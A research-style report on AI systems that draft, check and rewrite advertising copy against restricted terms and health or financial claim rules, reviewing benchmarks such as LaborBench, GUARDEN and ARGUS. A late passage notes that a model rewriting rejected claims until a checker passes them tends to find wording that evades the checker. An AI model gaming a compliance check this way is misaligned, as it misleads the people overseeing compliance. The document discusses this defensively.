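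An advertising system that "uses retrieval" may retrieve product data rather than law, so it helps developers to ask what it retrieves. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes a system for an online shop that retrieves product data to keep the copy accurate and uses separate checks for policy.

A search based on the draft would start by listing its titles, credentials, marks and superlatives, and any claims about health, money or the environment. It would then look up each item for every market. The list should also include what a reader would infer from the draft. "Your stomach will thank you" contains no restricted word, but a query about claims that a drink improves digestion could find the rule on health claims.

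None of these studies compared searches on requests with searches on drafts, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A checker that already has the policy in its prompt, like the one in *R^3* (2026), doesn't need to search for it.

Search results also depend on how the query is worded. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tested searches of Canadian case law with queries written in the style of lawyers and of ordinary people. The basic search systems always ranked the relevant cases higher for the lawyer-style queries. The lay query "Ex won't leave my house, keeps coming back in after I tell them ..." returned cases on similar topics that raised different legal issues. Results were generally best for Ontario and worse for British Columbia and Alberta.

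Rewriting the query helps. In the Canadian test, the gap between lay and expert wording narrowed when a model assisted the search, probably because the model wrote intermediate answers in legal terms. For Chinese statutes, *LegalMALR* (2026) proposes rewriting each question in several ways because a single reading of everyday language can miss the legal issue. For the kombucha, at least one query should contain "health claim", the regulation's term.

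### LaborBench: one question in fifty states

Some of the most detailed evidence on retrieving and applying rules across jurisdictions comes from American unemployment insurance. Each state has its own scheme, based on a common federal model but with many small differences. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling these differences into 200 pages of tables. *AI for Statutory Simplification* turned the 2023 edition into a benchmark called LaborBench, with questions such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from federal law.

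Retrieval raised the models' average score on yes-or-no questions from 54 to 66 per cent. Recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the models identified, rose from 52 to 81 per cent, but precision, the share of their "yes" answers that were right, rose only from 45 to 57 per cent. Retrieval made the models much better at detecting that a state had some rule on the subject, but they remained poor at determining whether it was the rule in question.

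The researchers also checked 30 answers by hand. The right section of law was among the five retrieved 93 per cent of the time, but even then only 77 per cent of the answers were right. In one case, Gemini correctly read Colorado's threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days, but misread almost identical wording in the federal statute as 20 weeks. The models dated from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

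A model can also cite a definition without applying it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) examines four explanations that models wrote under the Dutch Advertising Code. All four mentioned the article that defines advertising but generally didn't work through its conditions. A developer can turn each condition into a separate question the model must answer before deciding.

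### Three survey tools and an incomplete answer key

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three specialised tools on 1,647 LaborBench questions. Two were the fifty-state survey features of the commercial legal databases Westlaw and Lexis+. The third was STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build.

STARA splits a legal code into provisions and attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent sections needed to understand each one. A language model then judges whether each provision answers the question. To save computing time, a keyword filter can first discard provisions that look irrelevant.

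The table includes the earlier result for ordinary retrieval.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool identified far too many states as allowing food stamp debts to be deducted from unemployment benefits. It counted laws that allow deductions for child support. Lexis+ missed most of the relevant provisions. In advertising, false positives like Westlaw's would remove lawful words from the copy, while omissions like those of Lexis+ would leave unlawful words in.

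The test put Westlaw at some disadvantage because its tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut background from each question. Lexis+ accepted the full text, but in a side test, 12 of its 24 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that contradicted the Department of Labor's tables. The researchers checked each one against the statutes and found that 135 were correct and missing from the tables. For example, the tables omitted five states' support for unemployed people who start businesses. Minnesota's programme is called CLIMB, so a keyword search could easily miss it.

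The corrected score of 92 per cent isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers rechecked only STARA's errors in full. On three sample questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false alarms and 3 of Lexis+'s 8 also turned out to be correct. Provisions that both STARA and the Department missed remain uncounted.

STARA takes about 3.3 hours to survey fifty states on one question, or 50 minutes if it runs four tasks at once. Either is too slow for someone waiting for a model to draft a kombucha advertisement. A company could instead run the survey for each common term in advance, have a lawyer check the results, and let the drafting model search them.

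### Legal research tools since the Stanford study

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of commercial legal research tools, is now dated; its results first appeared in 2024. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34 per cent of the time. All three made fewer errors than general-purpose models such as GPT-4. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

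*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions while answering 413 questions written by practising American lawyers. An answer passed only if it cited valid sources and met every criterion, typically about nine.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 42.9 per cent, up from 8.7 per cent without tools. It earned 85.4 per cent of the available partial credit, so many of its failures were incomplete answers. Someone who only wants to know whether a word is lawful doesn't need a full legal memo, but the models missed at least one of the most important points on 29.5 per cent of questions.

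Searching more didn't reliably produce better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of any model, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5 per cent. Models averaged a 20.4 per cent pass rate on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities or conflicting ones, compared with 29.9 per cent on the rest. A question about the term "engineer" in Ontario would require this, because the regulator's FAQs are stricter than the statute.

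### When a search finds nothing

A search for "probiotic" in the text of Regulation 1924/2006 finds nothing, because the word appears in separate guidance. A model that took the empty result as permission to use the word would write an unlawful advertisement.

LaborBench contains a direct example of this error. In one experiment, the researchers told models to infer "no" if none of the retrieved sections seemed relevant, which happened almost a fifth of the time. In those cases, when the correct answer was "yes", the models gave it only 12 per cent of the time.

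STARA missed 69 provisions that the Department had listed, 24 of them on two questions where the states' wording varies widely. Its keyword filter sometimes discarded the relevant text before the language model could read it. STARA also searched only statutes, so it missed a rule on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had put in regulations or policy documents.

An empty result is less reliable when the search has lower recall. Suppose a company looks up 100 words, of which 30 are restricted, and the search never returns a rule for an unrestricted word. With STARA's recall of 87 per cent, about 4 of the 74 empty results would be for restricted words, or 5 per cent. With Lexis+'s recall of 29 per cent, it would be about 21 of 91, or 23 per cent. The mix of words is invented and the recall figures come from unemployment law, but relying on an empty result is much riskier with the weaker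 search.

A model may also choose a rule that only resembles the right one. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several legal holdings a cited case stood for. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one and included "none of these" as an option. Six generative models, most of them inexpensive, still chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those items.

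Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, made this mistake in 30 per cent of the items, but it also rejected all the holdings in 26 per cent of the items that contained the right one. When the best generative model's answer was accepted only if a model of Jev's type agreed, its wrong citations fell by half, but more items had to be sent to a person.

The best remedy is to require the model to have evidence before it calls a word free to use. For "psychologist" in Britain, it can cite the HCPC's list of protected titles, which the HCPC explains does not include the word alone. A document store can include such entries for common unrestricted terms. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea indirectly. It found that search generally made models worse at declining unanswerable questions, but that they declined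 more often when the results contained negative evidence.

If the search finds neither a restriction nor evidence that the word is free to use, the system should report that the answer is unknown and list the collections it searched. *LabourCrew* (2026), a system for questions about Bangladesh's labour law, links each substantive claim to an exact passage of the statute and can mark an answer "undecided". A writer can usually replace a word of unknown status in the kombucha advertisement easily, but should ask the regulator or a lawyer about a protected title or a financial promise.

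### Rulings, guidance and private standards

Statutes that forbid misleading impressions rarely list them, and much of the detail is in regulators' decisions and advice. *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, from Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, recommends avoiding advertisements that imply an AI service can replace a qualified therapist. A natural slogan for such a service, "the therapist in your pocket", could conflict with this advice, which a search limited to Acts of Parliament wouldn't find.

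A document store for advertising should therefore include rulings and guidance, each labeled with its legal status to help a model distinguish a binding rule from a regulator's cautious reading of one. Past rulings will never cover every slogan, so a person should review new implied claims about health or money.

Certification marks are also difficult because the standard behind a mark may be private. The standards body ISO, for example, sells its standards, so a web search may return only a summary. A developer can buy a licence to put the full text in the store, but the text won't show whether a particular product has passed. If the kombucha company wants a "certified vegan" logo in its advertisement, the model should ask for the certificate and the certifier's terms of use. The software can then check the certifier's public register, if there is one. If the company can't supply the certificate,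 the model should leave the logo out.

### Start dates and transition periods

An expired rule can remain in a legal code for decades. Michigan's still contains a formula for benefits that applies only to claims from before October 2000, and STARA reported it as the state's method. One section of Vermont's code contains a wage test that applied from 1988 to 1993, directly above its replacement. A search that ranks text by similarity is likely to score the old and current versions about equally, because both discuss the same subject in nearly the same words.

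*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal AI systems with retrieval now tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, and that better text matching won't solve this. A more promising remedy is to store start and end dates with every rule and use them to discard rules that don't apply before ranking the rest. The prompt should also state the date. Legal Research Bench gave models an explicit date wherever the law might change, and questions about whether a rule was still valid were no harder than average.

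Those dates must be kept current. For each question in the Australian benchmark, Epstein recorded the source's address, the date of access, an exact quotation and the date the rule took effect. A program fetches the source again and checks that the quotation is still there. This catches changes to a page, but it can miss a new document that replaces the old one if the old one stays online. The old article behind Epstein's error about rheumatic fever could have passed such a check.

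The relevant date is when the advertisement will run, which may be months after the model writes it. A "climate-friendly" banner that a German shop ordered in August 2026 for an October sale had to comply with the EU rules that took effect on 27 September. Transition periods can also depend on facts that no legal database contains. For example, whether an American winery can use "California champagne" depends on when the government approved its label, so a model needs to get that date from the user before writing the term.

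## Checking and rewriting drafts against the rules

A company can find the right rule, in force on the right date, and still publish an unlawful sentence if nobody checks the draft against the rule properly. Software usually does this check in one of four ways. It can match words against a list, score the draft with a classifier trained on past decisions, have a language model compare the draft with the text of the rule, or test the draft against logical conditions worked out from the rule in advance.

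### One sentence through four checkers

Suppose the supplement company in Berlin has learned that it can't write "supports immunity" for German buyers. Its next draft reads "Our capsules keep you on your feet while the whole office is sneezing." Readers will still conclude that the capsules protect them from colds. EU law covers health claims that a seller suggests or implies, so the new sentence is also a health claim, and it isn't authorised. The sentence is invented, but the design of each checker suggests how it would handle it.

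A *word list* containing "immunity", "immune" and "cold" finds no match, so the sentence passes. Adding "sneezing" to the list would catch it, but would also flag tissue advertisements that mention sneezing.

A *trained classifier* learns from thousands of labelled advertisements to score new ones. It would probably catch the sentence if its training data included similar hints about colds, but probably not if the data consisted mostly of blunt claims such as "cures flu". A score alone also doesn't show the company which words to change.

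A *language model given the rule text* checks the sentence against the EU's definition of a health claim. A current model would very likely detect the hint and could cite the word "implies" in the definition. It might also flag "a hot lemon drink for sneezing season", which arguably only describes when people drink it.

A *compiled rule* is a set of yes-or-no questions joined by "and", "or" and "not". A simplified version of the EU rule would be:

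unlawful = H and not (L and C)

H means that the draft suggests a health benefit, L that the claim is on the EU's approved list, and C that the product meets the conditions for that claim. The sentence about the sneezing office is unlawful because H is true and L is false. For "vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system", H and L are both true, so the result depends on C and the company has to look up how much vitamin C each capsule contains.

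A compiled rule still depends on whether H is true, which the word list couldn't determine. A language model usually makes that judgment, so some of the model's mistakes carry over to the rule.

| Checker | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The draft and a list of terms | Matching words | Paraphrases, and lawful uses of listed words |
| Trained classifier | The draft, after training on labelled examples | A label or score | New rules and unfamiliar wording |
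| Model given the rule | The draft and the rule text | A verdict with reasons | Broad rules, and reasons that don't support the verdict |
| Compiled rule | The draft, the conditions and facts about the product | An answer to each condition, and a verdict | Vague or missing conditions, and facts the draft doesn't show |

### Does the rule text help?

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* compares three small language models with a simple trained classifier. The researchers used 1,143 English-language Instagram posts by influencers listed on a Dutch register. The models had to decide whether each post was an advertisement, which a regulator needs to know before checking whether it follows the rules.

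The set contained 592 disclosed advertisements, 127 undisclosed ones and 424 ordinary posts. The researchers deleted labels such as "#ad" from the disclosed advertisements because a word list can easily find them. A word list would miss a post in which an influencer praises an eyeshadow palette and tags the brand without mentioning payment.

The study's main measure was F1, the same combination of precision and recall that CrossLex uses for citations. Precision is the share of a checker's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. A checker that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, which lowers its F1.

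Each model received three prompts. The first only named the relevant Dutch advertising codes, the second gave their full text, and the third added the official explanatory notes.

| Model | Names only | Full text | Text and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The rule text made little difference, and GPT-5 nano's recall fell from 0.91 to 0.86 when it had the text and notes. The models had probably learned from their training data what advertising looks like, and the Dutch definition is close to the everyday one. The result may not hold for rules that define terms differently from everyday usage. In Epstein's Australian tests, supplying the clause corrected most of the wrong answers.

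The trained classifier, which relied on single words and word pairs, scored 0.88, ahead of GPT-4.1 nano. Its F1 fell by more than 30 points on 95 posts that the expert annotators had disagreed about or found unclear, while the scores of the two better language models fell by a little over 10. Implied claims are often ambiguous in the same way, so a company that picks a classifier on its overall score may find that it handles them poorly.

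Including the rule text in the prompt did improve the models' explanations. Two research assistants with legal knowledge assessed explanations for 60 posts. About 80 per cent of the explanations cited no provision when the prompt only named the codes, compared with under 6 per cent when it included the text. The average helpfulness rating rose from 3.3 out of 5 to between 4.1 and 4.4. Even with the text and notes, 31 per cent of GPT-5 nano's explanations contained an unclear citation.

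### How GUARDEN checks a picture

An advertisement can make a claim with a picture, such as a cartoon mascot that draws children to a casino. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack et al., 2026) presents GUARDEN, a system that compiles written rules and checks images against them.

GUARDEN compiles each rule once, before it processes any image. A language model (GPT-5.4 in the experiments) splits the rule into smaller ones and joins them with "and", "or" or "not". A second prompt produces a score for the split, a critique and a judgement of whether any part is simple enough to leave alone. The model revises the split until the score reaches the maximum or stops improving, and GUARDEN keeps the best version.

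The software repeats this for each part until it has a tree in which every branch ends in a simple question about an image. Each question is about either an object and its state ("is the food uncovered?") or how two objects relate ("is the obstruction inside the corridor?").

To check an image, GUARDEN first uses a model to list the objects and relations that the questions mention. Other programs then locate the objects, read any printed text and estimate how far away things are. Fixed rules about position and depth determine whether one object is inside, above or near another. The result is a *scene graph*, a record of the objects in the image, their states and their relations.

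Object detectors can fail on abstract or technical names, so if the detector's confidence is below 0.8, a model suggests a plainer word for the same object and the detector tries again. GUARDEN then answers the simple questions from the scene graph and works up the tree to a verdict.

### A casino mascot under two versions of a rule

Kim and colleagues used an online casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot to show how GUARDEN adapts to Britain's October 2022 change to its rule on gambling advertisements. The old rule compared an advertisement's appeal to under-18s with its appeal to adults. GUARDEN compiled it into three questions joined by "or": did the character, the text or the advertisement as a whole appeal more to under-18s than to adults? All three answers were no, so the advertisement passed.

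The new rule forbids strong appeal to under-18s, however much the advertisement also appeals to adults. GUARDEN compiled it as:

violation = (the character, the text or the whole advertisement strongly appeals to under-18s) and not (the advertiser took steps to limit that appeal)

The mascot had strong appeal and GUARDEN found no such steps, so the verdict changed to a violation. Both verdicts matched the rulings in the case. The developers only had to compile the new rule. Anyone who doubts the verdict can see which answer produced it.

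The question about the advertiser's steps can't always be answered from the image alone. A casino might restrict an advertisement to adults' accounts, for instance, and nothing in the picture would show it. Many advertising rules depend on such facts, including the evidence for a supplement's claims, which is in the maker's files rather than on the label.

### GUARDEN's scores on British rulings

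To test GUARDEN, Kim and colleagues collected 126 rulings by Britain's Advertising Standards Authority and used image generators to produce ten pictures for each case. They then removed or corrected the offending detail to make lawful pictures that otherwise looked almost the same. General misleading claims made up about a quarter of the violations, and claims about medicines and health products about 8 per cent.

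The table compares GUARDEN with models that simply received the rules in their prompts. The paper gives recall and F1, from which approximate precision can be calculated.

| Checker | Recall | F1 | Precision (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, given the rules | 57.5% | 57.1 | 57% |
| Gemma 4 26B with GUARDEN | 69.8% | 74.9 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, given the rules | 36.8% | 44.6 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 mini with GUARDEN | 80.0% | 79.8 | 80% |
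| Gemini 3.0 Pro, given the rules | 96.7% | 70.3 | 55% |

For every 100 violations in this test, GUARDEN with Gemma caught about 70 and wrongly flagged about 17 lawful items. Gemini 3.0 Pro caught 97 but wrongly flagged nearly 80. A company whose lawyer reads every flag might well prefer Gemini. In a tool that deletes whatever it flags, GUARDEN would remove fewer lawful claims but miss almost a third of the violations.

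GUARDEN's lead also depends on the model behind it. With Qwen 3.5 27B, it scored 71.4, only slightly ahead of CLUE (68.1), a rival method that checks a flat list of conditions. In another experiment, removing any one of four GUARDEN components took Gemma's score below the 57.1 it had reached with the rules alone, though these scores varied widely between runs. Logical structure seems to help only when the parts that fill in the answers work well.

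The pictures were artificial, and the people who checked them agreed only 75.8 per cent of the time on whether they looked plausible. Real advertisements may be harder or easier to read.

### Vague words and missing conditions

Vague terms such as "large", "small" and "many" caused 86 per cent of the mistakes in the compiled advertising rules. Most of the other mistakes were missing conditions, which are easier to fix. For example, GUARDEN's compiled rule on undisclosed advertising lacked a condition about when the rule applies. Adding it raised the rule's F1 from 1.3 to 100.

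A compiled rule allows this kind of repair because the error is in one place. For the same reason, an unnoticed error affects every advertisement the rule covers. A company should test each compiled rule on known lawful and unlawful examples before relying on it.

Past rulings often settle what a vague term means, but GUARDEN only applies written rules and can't reason from precedent. The researchers then gave it six past cases per rule and let it retrieve three of them for each case it checked. Its score on advertising rose from 74.9 to 77.3, but that gain is smaller than the variation between its runs.

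### Retraining a classifier for new policies

A trained classifier is harder to update than a compiled rule. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese internet company Tencent adapted a classifier to handle five new advertising policies on top of 32 existing ones. One of the new policies covers supplements that claim therapeutic effects, including through vague phrases such as "restoring physiological indicators".

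When policies change, old training labels can become wrong. Reviewers may have correctly approved an advertisement that a new policy forbids, so a classifier trained on their decision learns the wrong answer. Only 32,700 of Tencent's 680,700 labelled advertisements were examples of violations of the new policies.

ARGUS first trains the classifier on the new examples and about 40 per cent of the old data. It then reviews old decisions using three models. One writes an argument that an advertisement breaks a new policy, another writes a defence of the advertisement, and the third retrieves the policy text and decides between them. Training rewards the classifier for reaching the same decision with similar reasoning. A final round repeats this process for advertisements that the classifier passed with low confidence.

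| Training | Recall, old policies | Precision, new policies | Recall, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 85.8% | 37.4% | 44.3% |
| New examples only | 43.2% | 77.4% | 74.8% |
| ARGUS | 84.1% | 79.5% | 83.6% |

Training on the new examples alone taught the classifier the new policies, but it then missed more than half of the violations of the old ones. A company that fine-tunes its checker for one new rule should therefore retest it on all the others.

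Removing the defending model lowered precision on the new policies from 79.5 to 68.4 per cent, which suggests that a checker trained only on arguments for a violation becomes too strict.

Ji and colleagues also tested ARGUS on 2,000 advertisements that used tricks such as similar-sounding words or blurred images to evade detection. Its recall was 78.3 per cent on these, compared with 83.5 per cent on normal ones. The recall of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier fell from 71.1 to 44.0 per cent. ARGUS might do worse on paraphrases like the sneezing office, which replace the forbidden phrase altogether instead of disguising it.

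Tencent then ran ARGUS on a small part of its live traffic. The rate of missed violations fell from 1.42 to 0.92 per cent, and the false-positive rate from 0.35 to 0.32 per cent. The paper doesn't give the number of advertisements in the trial, so the small change in false positives could be due to chance.

### Replacing the policy document

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) is designed to assess whether chatbot answers are safe under whatever policy document the operator supplies, so a company can change the policy without retraining anything. The system retrieves relevant passages, then one model writes an argument that the answer breaks the policy and another writes a defense. After two rounds, a judge model rates the regulatory risk and the practical risk from 1 to 3 each. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe.

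The researchers replaced CourtGuard's original AI safety policies with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. In a set of 100 edits, half of them vandalism, CourtGuard classified 90 correctly. The underlying model got 86 right without the debate, and a model built to follow supplied policies also got 90. The four-edit difference is too small to show that the debate helped, but the result shows that replacing the policy document can be enough to adapt a checker to an unfamiliar subject.

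CourtGuard also evaluated 33 privacy and copyright cases using the relevant EU law as its policy. A legal expert agreed with it on 31 of them (93.9 per cent). The expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdict instead of deciding each case independently, which may have raised the agreement.

Nobody has published a test of CourtGuard on advertising, and its debates make it slower than a classifier. Suleymanov and colleagues also warn that a vague or overly broad policy could lead to too much automated censorship. If the Berlin company's policy document just said "avoid health claims", rejecting the approved claim about vitamin C would be a correct application of the policy, and the company would have to fix the document.

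### Compliance questions about Chinese shopping videos

Video makes checking harder because a seller can split a claim across speech, captions and pictures. *E-VAds* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 3,961 short videos on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Its five tasks include answering questions about possible violations of advertising regulations.

A model graded each answer on a five-point scale. The strict score counts only perfect answers, while the lenient score gives partial credit.

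| Who answered | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 80.4% | 95.1% |
| E-VAds-R1 (8B) | 27.9% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.5% | 47.7% |
| Keye-VL (8B) | 7.5% | 70.7% |

E-VAds-R1 is a small open model that had a strict score of 1.7 per cent before Liu and colleagues trained it on fewer than 3,000 questions from the benchmark. Of the models, Keye-VL has the lowest strict score and the highest lenient score, so the ranking depends heavily on how much credit a partly correct answer gets. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash date from 2025, and newer models may have closed some of the gap with the experts.

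The single compliance score doesn't separate forbidden superlatives such as "best" from other violations, so it can't show how well models handle China's list of banned expressions. EVADE, which Kim and colleagues list among related benchmarks, may be a closer match for disguised claims. It contains 2,833 texts and 13,961 images of evasive content from online shopping and draws on Chinese advertising law.

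### Automated monitoring by regulators

Regulators also use checkers, mainly to decide what their staff should read. The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system collects online advertisements, uses machine learning to pick out those likely to break a rule, and passes them to specialists. The ASA says the system processed 28 million advertisements in 2024.

At the 0.32 per cent false-positive rate in Tencent's live trial, a system checking 28 million lawful advertisements would wrongly flag about 90,000 of them. A regulator can narrow the search to one topic, such as weight-loss injections, and have a person confirm each case before contacting the advertiser.

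The Dutch self-regulatory body, Stichting Reclame Code, has a similar problem with influencers. Experts looking for hidden advertising spend much of their time on posts that contain none, and commercial keyword filters let through too many ordinary posts. The body must also justify its decisions in legal terms. A model that correctly identifies an advertisement but cites the wrong article could save staff some reading, but they would still have to write the reasons themselves.

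### Synonyms, hedges and deletions

GUARDEN, ARGUS and CourtGuard only return a verdict, so a person or another model still has to rewrite the sentence. Replacing the flagged words with synonyms can preserve an unlawful claim, and an overly cautious rewrite can remove a lawful one. The examples below are possible replacements for "supports immunity" on a page selling capsules to German buyers. The capsules contain enough vitamin C for the EU's approved claim.

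| Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| "Strengthens your natural defences" | Makes the same unapproved claim in other words |
| "May help to support immunity in some people" | Sounds careful but still suggests the benefit |
| "A capsule to take with breakfast" | Lawful, but drops a benefit the company could mention |
| "Contains vitamin C, which contributes to the normal function of the immune system" | Lawful, and keeps the benefit |

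The last version depends on a fact about the capsules, which a model can't get by rewording the sentence. A rewriting tool should therefore look for an approved claim that fits the product, and delete the benefit only if there is none. Likewise, it should look for a contract that backs the promise before it deletes the word "guaranteed".

The tool should then check the whole page again. If the approved sentence about vitamin C appears beside a photograph of sneezing colleagues, the page may again suggest that the capsules prevent colds, a claim the approved wording doesn't cover.

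### Claim Advisor and the pull of appealing claims

Companies also use models to write new claims. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes Claim Advisor, a tool built at Procter & Gamble. It searches old claims, writes new ones with GPT-4o, and uses a smaller fine-tuned model to predict which ones consumers will like.

The team ran three rounds of consumer research with 30 claims each. Consumers repeatedly chose the best and worst claims from small sets, and the team used their choices to sort the claims by appeal. Human experts wrote the first round's claims, and 20 per cent of them were highly appealing. Claim Advisor wrote the claims for the second and third rounds, using earlier results as examples. The highly appealing share rose to 33 per cent in the second round and 100 per cent in the third.

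Liang and colleagues measured appeal but did not report how many of the new claims were lawful. The tool can suggest claims from a log of those the company's lawyers have already approved, and staff can reuse them for a similar product. Other claims still need technical tests and legal review. Even an approved claim may be unlawful in another country, so the log should record the product, market and date of each approval.

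Selecting for appeal may also make the lawyers' work harder. The paper notes that consumers tend to trust phrases such as "clinically proven" even when the evidence is weak. A tool that learns from consumers' choices could favour such phrases whether or not the company has the evidence to support them.

One remedy is to have a checker review each claim and the model rewrite any rejected claim until it passes. But if every rewrite keeps the unlawful meaning, each attempt gives the checker another chance to miss it. If its misses were independent, a checker with GUARDEN's recall of 69.8 per cent would catch three such versions in a row only 34 per cent of the time (0.698³ ≈ 0.34), and an unlawful version would get through the other 66 per cent of the time. The misses probably aren't independent, but repeated rewriting still favours wording the checker fails to recognise. It would be safer to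 send a claim to a person after one failed rewrite, along with the original sentence and the reason the checker rejected it.

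## How to test a model on restricted terms

No public benchmark appears to be devoted to restricted terms, or to financial and health claims, across several jurisdictions. A company that wants to compare drafting models, or check a rewriting tool before buying it, therefore has to build its own test. A first version needs a few hundred prompts and at least one lawyer from each jurisdiction.

### Building the pairs

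The easiest way to start is with a grid. A tester might choose 20 terms, six jurisdictions, two speakers (one with the relevant licence and one without) and three kinds of document, such as a business card, a staff profile and a sales page, which makes 20 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 720 combinations. Lawyers mark each one lawful, unlawful or unclear. Any two combinations that differ in one detail and have opposite labels form a minimal pair. For product claims, the tester can vary the product instead of the speaker.

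| Text | What changes | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a psychologist" | Jurisdiction | Unregistered coach with a psychology degree, London | The same coach, Melbourne |
| "Clinical psychologist" | Registration | On the HCPC's register | Not on it, and hoping clients will think otherwise |
| "Guaranteed return" | Product | Fixed-rate savings account, UK | Share fund, UK |
| "Psychologist" | Document | Trainee's staff profile at a Californian public university | The same trainee's page selling private sessions |
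| "California champagne" | Date | Label approved in 2005 | A newcomer's label in 2026 |

The answer key should name the law behind each label. In the example, the London coach has a psychology degree so that the sentence doesn't mislead customers about the coach's qualifications.

Some pairs should differ in a detail that has no legal effect, such as whether the city is Melbourne or Sydney. If a model's answers differ within those pairs, its success on pairs with a legally relevant difference may be partly due to chance.

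The tester also has to balance the pairs, because a model may otherwise score well by using a shortcut. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much shortcuts can inflate scores. It tests nine models on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Most of its tasks are classifications, such as identifying the type of court or document, and many decisions contain the answer in their opening lines. On one Dutch task, a simple script that searched for the names of the possible answers scored 96 per cent, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 50 per cent. When Ovcharov masked those names, Qwen3 32B's score on the same task fell from 99.8 to 52.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's score barely changed.

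In a test of restricted terms, a model could use a country's name as a shortcut. If Germany is on the unlawful side of nearly every pair, a script that answers "unlawful" whenever it finds "Germany" will score as well as an expert on EU law. Each jurisdiction should therefore appear about equally often on both sides, and so should phrases such as "not registered". The London coach is an example of lawful use without registration, and a psychologist registered only in Britain who advertises in Melbourne is an example of unlawful use despite registration. Before testing any model, the tester should run a few such scripts and rebalance the items if any script scores well.

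### Answering, writing and correcting

A model may explain a rule correctly and then break it when writing an advertisement, so the test needs a separate score for each task. The London and Melbourne pair can supply all three tasks. In every version, the user has a psychology degree, is not on a professional register, and introduces themselves to clients as a psychologist.

| Task | Request | Wrong in Melbourne | Wrong in London |
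|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | "Can I use that title on my website?" | Says yes | Says no, or avoids the question |
| Writing | "Write a short, friendly bio for my website." | Uses the title or implies registration | Leaves the title out |
| Correcting | "Please tidy up this draft." (The draft contains the title.) | Keeps the title without comment | Removes or replaces the title |

Over-restriction is hardest to measure in the writing task because a model may leave out a lawful term for stylistic reasons. For example, if the user hadn't mentioned the title being tested, a model might use "relationship coach" instead in a London biography because it reads well. The tester can tell a few copywriters that the term is lawful and ask them to complete each request. If most of them don't use the term, the request can't show whether a model is avoiding it. The scoring guide should settle whether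 an accurate note, such as one saying that the coach isn't registered, counts as hedging.

Requests that leave out the city or the registration belong in a separate set, because they can't be classed as lawful or unlawful without that fact. The right response is to ask for it or state an assumption. Running every item with and without the rule in the prompt, as in Epstein's Australian test, shows whether the model failed to recall the rule or failed to apply it.

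A test of correction needs to measure more than compliance, because a model can make a draft lawful by rewriting most of it. *R^3* describes a Tencent system that corrects the speech and captions in rejected video advertisements. When the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward for compliance alone, 89.9 per cent of the corrected texts complied, but the system changed an average of 11.3 sentences per advertisement. After they added rewards for small edits and for keeping the meaning, and trained in two stages, compliance fell to 85.5 per cent and the average number of changed sentences fell to 7.5. The share of texts that were both compliant and coherent rose from 77.5 to 81.0 per cent.

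The system corrected 98.9 per cent of superlatives but only 76.2 per cent of misleading exaggerations, which suggests that testers should report implied claims separately from forbidden words. Every draft in the test broke a platform policy, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would damage a lawful draft.

### Three rates for 100 pairs

Suppose the test has 100 pairs, with one unlawful and one lawful item in each. Three rates summarise a model's results on each task:

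- The *violation rate* is the share of unlawful items in which the model uses or approves the term, or conveys the forbidden claim in other words.
- The *over-restriction rate* is the share of lawful items in which it avoids, refuses or hedges the term.
- *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it gets both items right.

| Model | Violation rate | Over-restriction rate | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
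| Always avoids the term | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always uses the term | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | about 50% | about 50% | about 25% |
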